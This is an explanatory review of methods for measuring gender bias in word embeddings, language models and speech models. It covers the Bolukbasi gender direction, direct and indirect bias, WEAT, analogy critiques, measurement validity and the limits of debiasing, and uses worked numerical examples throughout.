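# Measuring gender bias from word embeddings to language and speech models

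## Word vectors, language models, speech models and the idea of a bias measure

In language technology, a gender bias measure computes a number from some property of a model, which researchers interpret as how strongly the model associates gender with words, people or voices. The best-known family of such measures began in 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues located words along a "gender direction" in a space of word vectors. Others have since adapted the idea to language models that generate text and to models that process or produce speech. This is difficult because what can be measured differs by model: vectors for word embeddings, probabilities or finished sentences for language models, and a voice for speech models.

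### Words as vectors

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and the arrow from the origin to that point has a length and a direction. A word embedding is a vector of hundreds of numbers that represents a word. The program word2vec gets these numbers by predicting a given word's neighbours in the sentences where it occurs (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). After millions of predictions, words that occur near similar words have similar vectors. GloVe, another method, gets much the same result from counts of how often words occur together.

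"Similar" needs a definition here, and the standard one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. In an invented two-dimensional embedding, "doctor" might be (4, 3), "nurse" (3, 4) and "gravel" (−3, 4), so each vector has length 5. For "doctor" and "nurse", the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the angle is about 16 degrees. For "doctor" and "gravel", they add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Cosines range from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. They don't depend on length, so if "nurse" moves to (6, 8), its cosine with "doctor" is still 0.96. The early bias measures are averages and differences of cosines.

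Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a business that lends money. Modern language models compute contextual embeddings. The model starts from a fixed vector for "bank" and passes the sentence through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from the surrounding words, and by the last layer the two meanings of "bank" have very different vectors.

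Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the size of this change in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early models. On average, a static vector could account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. Ethayarajh also found that contextual vectors occupy a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, the vectors of two random words have a cosine close to 1. A cosine of 0.95 is high if random pairs average 0 but low if they average 0.99, so cosine-based scores from different models can't be compared without accounting for this baseline.

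### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In an illustration from Barolo, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8 per cent to "participants", 6 per cent to "women" and 5 per cent to "men". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens.

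A researcher can measure the probabilities or collect finished answers, and the two can give different impressions. Suppose "women" and "men" were the only candidates, and "women" was more likely by one percentage point. A procedure that always picks the likelier token would write "women" every time, which would look like a total preference.

The version of a model that a researcher tests also matters. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. A base model continues a text and has had no training in answering requests. Post-training then turns it into the assistant that people use. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the usual steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions and example answers. In preference training, developers collect human comparisons of the model's outputs and adjust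 the model towards the answers that people preferred. Both steps change the model's weights, the internal numbers that produce its behaviour, so measuring a base model is not the same as measuring its post-trained version.

One part of *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether a stereotyped concept in the prompt makes pronouns of the matching gender more probable. The researchers restricted this test to base models because post-trained models gave the pronouns negligible probability at that point in the text. For written answers, they instead used keywords to sort each response into female, male or neutral. The probability scores are more fine-grained, but they describe base models, which few members of the public talk to.

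### Models that hear and speak

Sound reaches a computer as a waveform, a long series of numbers that trace the vibration of the air. A speech encoder is a neural network that turns the waveform into a shorter series of vectors or discrete codes. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* that a program can easily split text into tokens, whereas a waveform has no obvious units and no separation between the linguistic content and the rest of the sound. The encoder's vectors can therefore carry traces of who is speaking along with what the person says.

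A speech language model takes audio as input and answers in text, speech or both. In one common design, an adapter reshapes the encoder's vectors so that a text language model can process them alongside ordinary tokens. Other designs model speech and text jointly and can generate speech themselves. The main alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text model answers the transcript, and a text-to-speech system reads the answer aloud. The text model receives only the words. Arora and colleagues note that this loses properties of the speaker, emotion and intonation, some of which a task may need. The loss is convenient for bias testing because the speaker's voice can't directly influence the text model.

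Listeners judge the gender of a voice largely by its pitch, or fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* puts the average at about 120 hertz for men and 200 hertz for women. Anatomy explains much of the gap, as men's vocal folds are about 16 millimetres long and women's about 10. Rosi and McGettigan (2025), in *Voice gender diversity*, a review of 45 studies, call pitch the most robust predictor of perceived gender. Formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, also play a significant role, and the evidence on breathiness is mixed. These cues affect how others perceive a voice but don't establish the speaker's gender.

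### Three things called gender bias

Researchers use "gender bias" for at least three things. The first is a learned association, as when the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he". The second is stereotyped output, such as a model making every nurse in its stories a woman. The third is unequal treatment or performance, as when a screening program rejects more qualified women than qualified men, or a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with women's voices. Each can occur without the others. A recogniser may fail on high-pitched voices even if it has learned no association between women and nursing. Similarly, a model's vectors may contain such an association without it affecting the task the model is used for.

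Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in systems for written text and found that many never said which behaviour was harmful, or to whom. They distinguish allocational harms, the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, from representational harms, such as demeaning a group or failing to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers named allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their measurements by later harms that they did not measure, for instance in résumé filtering. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, which makes it odder to justify a study of stereotypes by a hypothetical hiring decision.

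The kind of bias a measure can detect depends on the data it uses. Intrinsic measures use a model's internal vectors, so they can detect only learned associations. Extrinsic measures use what a system does in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give the example of a program that must work out whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a nurse and a farmer. If it makes more errors when the farmer is the woman, it performs unequally. A test that collects stories or job descriptions can detect stereotyped output. To detect unequal treatment, the researcher has to vary the person's gender, hold everything else constant and compare the results. Scores from next-token probabilities fall somewhere between intrinsic and extrinsic measures, because they come from the model's output layer but are taken before the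 model has written anything. They show an association at the point where it could affect word choice.

Many researchers hoped that an intrinsic score would stand in for an extrinsic one, since word vectors are easier to test than whole applications. The most common intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close two groups of words lie to two sets of attribute words. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test for people that dates from 1998. That test times how fast a person sorts words when two categories, such as "female" and "family", share a response key, and it treats faster sorting as a sign of a stronger association. Psychologists still dispute how reliable the test is and what it measures. Researchers first used WEAT to show that word vectors reproduce the patterns found in people. Its later use as a predictor of bias came,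 according to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

Nearly all studies in this field sort words, people and voices into female and male. This leaves out non-binary people and the harms that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes as misgendering and erasure. It also makes scores in the middle of the scale ambiguous. A score halfway between "she" and "he" might belong to a word that has nothing to do with gender, one that people use equally of women and men, or one that describes a non-binary person. Rosi and McGettigan report that listeners often place gender-diverse voices between the two categories, or hear a gender that does not match the speaker's own, but they warn that the binary rating scales in many experiments may have shaped these findings. Even within research on gender-diverse voices, 30 of the 45 studies included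 transgender women and only 13 included non-binary speakers. Many English tests depend on gendered pronouns, so *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) had to build new tests for Basque.

### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Researchers cannot observe bias directly, just as they cannot observe intelligence or social class. They infer it from things they can observe, and the inference may be wrong. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied two standard criteria from the social sciences to this problem, reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and it has construct validity to the extent that its score captures the concept it is named after.

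Their example from American health care shows how a score can look sensible but measure the wrong thing. Hospitals used models to find the patients who most needed extra care, and many of these models used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs because their access to care had differed, so a model may predict costs well and still measure need poorly.

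One test of construct validity is whether a score agrees with other measures of the same concept. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that ten instruments detected bias in ten frontier models but disagreed on the ranking. Another test is whether the score predicts behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores were sensitive to the order of the answer options, and their correlation with the models' behaviour was weak or even negative, so a low score on a sexism questionnaire is poor evidence that a model will behave well.

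Comparing two scores also requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that equal scores represent equal amounts of the concept in both settings. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Suppose that men add three centimetres and women add one. A man and a woman who both report 175 centimetres are then 172 and 174 centimetres tall. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the error runs in the same direction every time, but measuring people with a tape measure would.

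Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the true amount of the concept, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The condition holds if, among cases with the same true amount (ξ = y), the scores follow the same distribution in every group. On the dating website, the group is the person's gender. In a comparison of bias scores, it might be the model, the language of the test, or whether the test uses text or speech. Sühr and colleagues warn that invariance can't be assumed even between two language models, since developers train them further on different data and to different degrees. They also describe a worse case, in which a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may display a number even though the arm has no pulse.

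In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) applied this reasoning to stereotype scores by translating English test items into seven other languages and running them on ten open models of modest size. A score of 0.5 means no preference between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. The average was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi, and every model scored lower in every other language than in English. However, individual items stayed about as far from 0.5 after translation as before. An item's English score had a correlation of only 0.23 with its translated score, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English. The Hindi scores held up well when Kumar reworded the items within Hindi, so they were not just noise. The lower average fits weaker stereotypes, but it fits equally well with preferences that are just as strong, follow a different pattern across the items and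 cancel out in the mean.

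## The 2016 measures: gender direction, direct bias and analogies

The measures began with static embeddings that Google had trained with word2vec on a collection of news articles and then published. They contain a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) took the 50,000 most frequent and kept only the lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 letters, which left 26,377. It then scaled every vector to length 1. The cosine between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, w · v, which keeps the formulas short.

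Counting how often "nurse" follows "female" and how often it follows "male" would make nursing look like a male occupation. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume anyway. Word vectors draw on all of a word's surroundings, and in the Google News vectors "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male".

The researchers began by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measuring how far each occupation word lay along the difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the male end. Ten crowd workers in the United States also judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The words' positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with these judgements and 0.81 with the same words'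 positions in a separate GloVe embedding.

### From ten word pairs to one direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable basis for a measure, because a word like "man" can also mean humanity or be a verb, as in "man the station". The researchers therefore combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she–he, her–his and herself–himself), two of family words (mother–father and daughter–son), one of first names (Mary–John) and four of general words for women and men (female–male, woman–man, girl–boy and gal–guy). To check the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", or by stereotype, such as "sewing". They then sorted each word by which member of a pair it lay closer to. Depending on the pair, this correctly classified 75 to 93 per cent of the definitional words and 75 to 91 per cent of the stereotypical ones. Because the pairs capture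 both kinds of gender about equally well, separating the two requires a further list of words.

The next step is to centre each pair. For a pair x and y, the researchers computed the midpoint μ = (x + y)/2 and subtracted it from both words:

x − μ = (x − y)/2  and  y − μ = −(x − y)/2

Subtracting the midpoint removes what the two words have in common, such as parenthood for "mother" and "father". This leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, each equal to half the difference between the words.

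Ten pairs give twenty such vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and each accounts for a share of the total variance. The gender direction, g, is the first component, scaled to length 1. PCA does not determine which way g points along its line, so the researcher has to choose which end to call female.

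The centring is easy to get wrong. In one passage Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a PCA of the ten difference vectors, but their formal algorithm centres each pair. Responsibly, an open-source toolkit that reimplements the measures, uses the centred version, and its developers call the other description a mistake in a code comment. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs. If the inputs are all "female minus male" differences, this subtracts the gender direction the researcher is looking for.

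Suppose two word pairs have the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), with gender on the horizontal axis. Subtracting their mean, (2, 0), leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), so the first principal component is vertical. Centring each pair on its own mean instead gives (1, 0.25), (−1, −0.25), (1, −0.25) and (−1, 0.25). The first component is now horizontal and accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (Vargas and Cotterell, 2020) proves that vectors centred in this way always add up to zero, so the method is a proper PCA and subtracts nothing further.

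Bolukbasi and colleagues state only that the first component explains the majority of the variance. They found that the share drops much more steeply after the first component for the gender pairs than for ten random vectors, where it declines gradually. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) made a similar comparison with pairs of random words and also found roughly one important gender direction. In a student replication on the Google News vectors, *Visualizing the Debiasing of a Word Embedding*, the top two components together explained about 70 per cent of the variance. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, put the first component at about 48 per cent and the first five at nearly 80. Responsibly does not define a direction if the first component explains less than half of the variance, so a share of 48 per cent would fail its test. One direction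 clearly stands out, but the pairs also differ in many ways that it does not capture.

### Direct bias

Direct bias is the average overlap between the gender direction and a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c, summed over the words w in N

The exponent c sets how strictly the score treats small cosines. At c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine. At c = 2, a cosine of 0.6 contributes 0.36 and a cosine of 0.1 only 0.01, so words with a slight gender leaning add almost nothing to the score. At c = 0, every word with a nonzero cosine counts as 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this strictest setting for cases like college admissions, where even a slight preference by gender would be unacceptable. In practice, word vectors almost never have a cosine of exactly 0, so nearly every embedding would get the maximum score at c = 0.

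Direct bias at c = 1 was 0.08 for 327 occupation words in the Google News vectors, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. Responsibly's version gives 0.073 on the same vectors. These scores are hard to judge without a baseline. A random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, and in 100 dimensions the average is about 0.08. Real word vectors don't point in random directions, but the calculation shows that the same score can be well above chance in one embedding and equal to chance in another.

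The absolute value also hides which way each word leans. Suppose the unit vectors for "nurse", "engineer" and "librarian" have cosines with g of 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2, with positive numbers on the female side. Direct bias at c = 1 is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4. If every sign is reversed, so that "engineer" leans female and the other two lean male, the score is still 0.4, so a stereotype and its reverse score the same. An average that kept the signs would change from 0.13 to −0.13, but it could hide bias when words lean in opposite directions, because one word at 0.6 and another at −0.6 would average to zero.

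A cosine of zero may not be the neutral point, either. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further out. They speculated that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason. Since even "male" falls on the female side, a small positive cosine for an occupation is weak evidence of a female association.

The set N also depends on human judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the gendered words in the vocabulary and treated the rest as neutral. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as "woman" and "brother" and removed false hits such as "mating", which left 218 gender-specific words. When in doubt, they called a word neutral, as they did with clothing. The list still contains "feminism", "diva", "handyman" and "deer". A classifier then extended it to 6,449 entries from the vocabulary of 3 million.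 In *Replicating 'Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemakers?'*, Ellis, Polanco and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the same 218 words and got 6,399 entries, 88 per cent of which were also among the original 6,449.

### Indirect bias

Two neutral words can also be similar to each other because both lean the same way. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of these words refers to a gender. Indirect bias is the share of a similarity that disappears once the gender component is gone. Each vector splits into a part along g and a remainder, w⊥ = w − (w · g)g, and the measure is

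β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥)/(|w⊥| |v⊥|)] / (w · v)

The fraction inside the brackets is the cosine of the two remainders. For example, suppose the first of three coordinates is gender, with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The cosine of w and v is 0.36 + 0.384 = 0.744. With the first coordinate removed, the cosine is 0.6. So β = (0.744 − 0.6)/0.744, and gender accounts for about 19 per cent of the similarity.

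For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67 per cent, and for "waitress" and "softball" it was 35 per cent. For "pitcher" and "softball" it was −1 per cent, which means that removing gender made the two words very slightly more similar. That fits common sense, since pitchers play softball. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent record of how much of a similarity is "really" due to gender. The percentage describes how the similarity changes when one component is removed, and any error in the gender direction affects it.

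### The analogy generator

Word vectors had become famous for solving analogies. Given "man is to king as woman is to what?", simple arithmetic on the vectors leads to "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues turned this into a search for pairs. They fixed "she" and "he" and scored every pair of words x and y by how nearly parallel its difference was to theirs:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

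The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. For vectors of length 1, a distance of at most 1 means an angle of at most 60 degrees. Without the limit, "her" would be the best female partner for the vast majority of words because it is much more feminine than they are. An older scoring rule, which also required the two differences to have similar lengths, produced pairs with no visible link to gender, such as "eight" and "seven".

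The researchers showed each of the 150 best pairs to ten crowd workers, who judged whether it made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. For 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", at least half the workers said the analogy made sense. The paper reports that at least five workers called 29 pairs stereotyped, but its appendix shows 38 pairs with five or more such votes and 29 with six or more. The reported figure of 19 per cent therefore depends on a threshold of six votes, and with a threshold of five it would be 25 per cent. All ten workers called the pair "midwife" and "doctor" stereotyped, and nine said the same of "sewing" and "carpentry".

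The pair in the paper's title, "computer programmer" and "homemaker", is not among the 150. It came from the older kind of puzzle, in which the researcher supplies three words and the program returns a fourth. When Ellis and colleagues ran the pair generator, it matched "homemaker" with "schoolteacher" and ranked that pair only 774th. Neither procedure can repeat a word, so neither can return "computer programmer" for both women and men. Later critics of the analogies discussed this restriction.

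### What removing the direction assumes

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the gender direction to alter the vectors. They subtracted the component along g from each neutral word's vector and rescaled the rest to length 1. A second step moved the vectors of pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both words in a pair. Direct bias must then be zero, whatever else the vectors contain. In Responsibly's version, it falls from 0.073 to about two billionths.

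The analogies are a somewhat more independent check. The share that workers called stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The nine remaining pairs include "hostess" with "bartender" and "ballerina" with "dancer", and all nine contain a word from the list of 218 gender-specific words. Two neutral words no longer differ along g, so only pairs with a word from the list can still score highly, and the choice of list determines where the test can find stereotypes afterwards.

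The procedure assumes that gender bias lies along a straight line, or at least in a flat subspace. Vargas and Cotterell tested this with a version that could also remove curved patterns. Across five kinds of curve, it did no better than the original on association tests, occupations or indirect bias, and they concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the bias. This supports the linear assumption over the curves they tested, but it doesn't show that one line is enough.

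Kresin and colleagues removed the components one by one from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a third kind of static embedding. Removing the first reduced direct bias to nearly zero, while removing only a later one had almost no effect. Much of this follows from the definition of direct bias, because the later components are at right angles to the first. The WEAT results are more informative, as scores changed slowly and irregularly when components were removed, and no single component accounted for them.

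### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, developed WEAT in parallel. It starts from four word lists. X and Y are the target words, for instance terms for mathematics and for the arts. A and B are the attribute words, here male and female terms. The association of one word w with the attributes is

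s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the test statistic adds this up over the two target lists:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over X − Σ s(y, A, B) over Y

To see whether chance could explain the result, the researcher pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the proportion of divisions that give a larger value than the original. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 divisions. The effect size is

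d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors from 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were associated with career words and female names with family words, with d = 1.81. With male and female terms, d was 1.06 for mathematics against the arts and 1.24 for science against the arts. All three differences were statistically significant. The corresponding tests on people had given 0.72, 0.82 and 1.47, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words.

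The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two target lists separate, not how strong the associations are. Suppose two mathematics words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with the male terms, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The means differ by 0.12, the standard deviation is 0.063, and d is 1.9. If all four associations were ten times weaker, d would still be 1.9, so an embedding with weak but cleanly separated associations can have the same effect size as one with strong associations.

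Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics* shows how WEAT relates to direct bias. Subtracting the sum of the vectors in B from the sum in A gives a direction, much like g. Doing the same with X and Y gives a second direction, and the WEAT statistic is the dot product of the two, divided by the number of words in A. Direct bias compares single words with the gender direction only, while WEAT adds a second concept, a sign and a significance test. Reversing the stereotype in the example changes the WEAT result from 1.9 to −1.9 but would leave direct bias the same.

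WEAT also drops the matched pairs and PCA, so it doesn't check whether the attribute words agree on a common direction. It needs no list of neutral words, but it gives a result only for one choice of four lists, not an average for the whole embedding. Because it needs only vectors and cosines, researchers could later apply it to recorded speech.

### What the measures require

All of these measures need one vector per word. Static embeddings provide one, but contextual embeddings give a word a different vector in each context, so the researcher has to pick one or take an average. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applied the 2016 method to recent language models and averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 contexts.

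These measures also depend on agreement about which words define gender. The gender direction requires matched pairs of words and WEAT requires two lists, and the scores can change with the words chosen. It is unclear whether names should be included. The 2025 study used the original pairs but dropped "Mary" and "John" because it went on to study first names.

Measuring direct bias also requires a list of words that ought to be neutral, and choosing them requires a judgement about society. Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender associations of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. One can read these associations as an accurate record of the labour market or as a bias to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted that such associations might be useful in some applications but recommended neutrality as the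 default. They left open how to draw up the list in languages with grammatical gender, where most nouns carry a gender marker.

Finally, the difference between female and male words has to be roughly linear, and for a single score it has to lie mostly along one direction. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) swapped the gender of the gendered word in 400 sentences and compared ELMo's vectors for the occupation words before and after. It found two main components instead of one. The first separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the second separated occupations such as "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse". A direct bias score computed along the first component alone would miss much of the occupational stereotype.

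## How stable the original measures are, and whether they predict behaviour

On static embeddings, a different but equally reasonable choice of words or formula often gives a different bias score.

### Changing the seed words

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupation words in the Google News vectors ten times, each time with a different one of the ten original gender pairs. Whether an occupation leaned female or male often depended on the pair, and only about a quarter leaned the same way with all ten. Fleiss' kappa for agreement between the pairs was 0.45, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. A change of direction means little for a word whose score is close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues also measured the size of the changes. On average, 69 per cent of switches from one pair to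 another moved a word's score by more than one standard deviation, estimated from about 48,000 frequent words.

Small changes to the scored word matter too. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

A word can lean female by one pair and male by another because the differences between the words in each pair point in different directions. Across the ten pairs, these differences have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is high for word vectors (differences between random words average about 0) but still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose one pair points along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87). A word at (0.3, −0.4) has a dot product of 0.3 with the first and about −0.2 with the second, so it leans female by the first pair and male by the second.

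Zhang and colleagues also scored words with a known or widely assumed gender, including animal names such as "lioness" and traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of traits that people considered desirable in women or in men. The average agreement between the scores and the expected gender was 0.42 for the animals and 0.17 for the traits. For the traits, agreement was 0.45 when the scores were based on the pair mother–father but 0.07 when they were based on woman–man, although the two pairs look interchangeable.

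These results are for single word pairs, and a direction built from all ten pairs should be more stable. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the she–he pair to rank occupations and generate analogies.

The choice of scoring formula also affects the results. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 embeddings for each combination of text collection and algorithm, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Most words kept similar scores. They also compared three scoring formulas, whose scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words but often differed in how a given word's score changed from one gender pair to another. Training more embeddings would average out the random variation, but it wouldn't show which gender pair or formula to use.

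Researchers often reuse seed words from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers and found little guidance on how to choose them. Their code was not public, so van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote all of it and trained new embeddings on New York Times articles, Wikipedia and two genres of Goodreads book reviews. Most of the original findings held up:

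- **Choice of words.** Six published lists of female words had very different cosines with "unpleasantness", so a study's conclusion could depend on which list it borrowed.
- **Pairing.** When the researchers shuffled the pairs, so that "herself" stood opposite "man" and "woman" opposite "his", the first principal component no longer separated female from male words. Such pairs differ in grammar as well as gender, and PCA picks up both. WEAT averages over each list, so the order of the words can't affect it.
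- **Similarity between the lists.** Lists with similar meanings are harder to tell apart along the direction they define. On a scale where 1 means complete separation, family terms such as "brother" and "sister" scored 0.968, but the male and female first names from WEAT scored only 0.093.

The result for names comes from the New York Times embeddings, which the researchers trained on about 7 million words. Many names may be rare in so small a collection, so the result doesn't overturn the WEAT result, which came from embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens. But it means a list that works on one collection may fail on another.

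Van der Togt and colleagues could not reproduce Antoniak and Mimno's vocabulary sizes. For Wikipedia, they found 228,318 distinct words, while Antoniak and Mimno had reported 546,828. Antoniak and Mimno had also reported that, on Wikipedia, the first component explained less variance when the two seed lists were more similar. Van der Togt and colleagues found the same trend on Wikipedia and the New York Times, but on the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed.

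### What the analogies show

The standard solver behind "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "computer programmer", adds the vector for "woman", and returns the word nearest to the result that isn't one of the three input words. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed this restriction in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, the solver returned "computer programmer". For "he is to doctor as she is to", it returned "nurse" with the restriction and "doctor" without it.

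Neither version is a fair test of bias, because the solver has to change the input word when the rule excludes it and usually repeats the word otherwise, whether or not the word has a gender stereotype. Without the rule, the solver also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies drops from 74 to 21 per cent. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted in an appendix that the definition excludes the input word because it is often the nearest word.

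Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for "homemaker". The vectors for "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, so subtracting one and adding the other moves the result only a short way from the third word, and the answer will be one of that word's close neighbours. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine of 0.50, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs. The same query with "apple" in place of "computer programmer" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender.

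Zhang and colleagues conclude that the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is due to similarity rather than gender bias. This goes further than their evidence. Similarity explains why the answer lies near "computer programmer", but not why it is "homemaker" rather than another neighbour. "Homemaker" was also the most female occupation along the she–he difference, which is more direct evidence of the association than the analogy is.

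The objection about barred words applies only partly to Bolukbasi and colleagues' own pair generator. It can't return "doctor" and "doctor" among the best pairs, because a word minus itself is a zero vector, which scores 0. But the generator searches for two different words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he", rather than for a female counterpart to "doctor", so leaving out identical words follows from its aim. However, it will produce 150 best pairs from any embedding, including one with few stereotypes. A striking pair is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the share of pairs that crowd workers called stereotyped is more informative.

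The similarity objection is also weaker here. Zhang and colleagues say the generator requires a distance of exactly 1 between the two words, which would fix their cosine at 0.5. The original formula requires a distance of at most 1 and then ranks the pairs by direction.

A more serious problem is that the output depends on arbitrary settings. Nissim and colleagues used the generator's formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to". With the original settings, the answer was "midwife". A distance limit of 0.9 gave "nurse" and a limit of 0.8 gave "doctors". With the original distance limit but a vocabulary of 100,000 words instead of 50,000, the answer became "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency. There is no set of correct answers to show which settings are right.

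Researchers also choose which analogies to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a study of racial bias in which Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed their queries. The published analogy linked "black" with "criminal" and "caucasian" with "police", but the vectors had paired "black" with "police" and "caucasian" with "criminal". Manzini and colleagues had looked through the top answers for a biased example and found one despite the reversed query. They corrected the mistake in later versions of the paper.

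### What remains after removing the gender direction

Removing the gender direction makes direct bias zero by construction, so only a different measure can show whether other gender information remains. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original Google News vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the 1,000 words into two groups based only on their vectors. Before debiasing, the groups matched the original gender leaning of 99.9 per cent of the words. After debiasing, they still matched for 92.5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

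They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original leaning of 88.9 per cent of the words from the debiased vectors, compared with 98.3 per cent before debiasing. For a version of GloVe whose developers had tried to confine gender to one removable coordinate during training, accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 96.5 per cent.

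The clusters remain after the gender direction is removed because that direction accounts for only a small part of most similarities. If two word vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction, that component contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their cosine. Removing it and rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives a cosine of 0.46/0.96, or about 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver".

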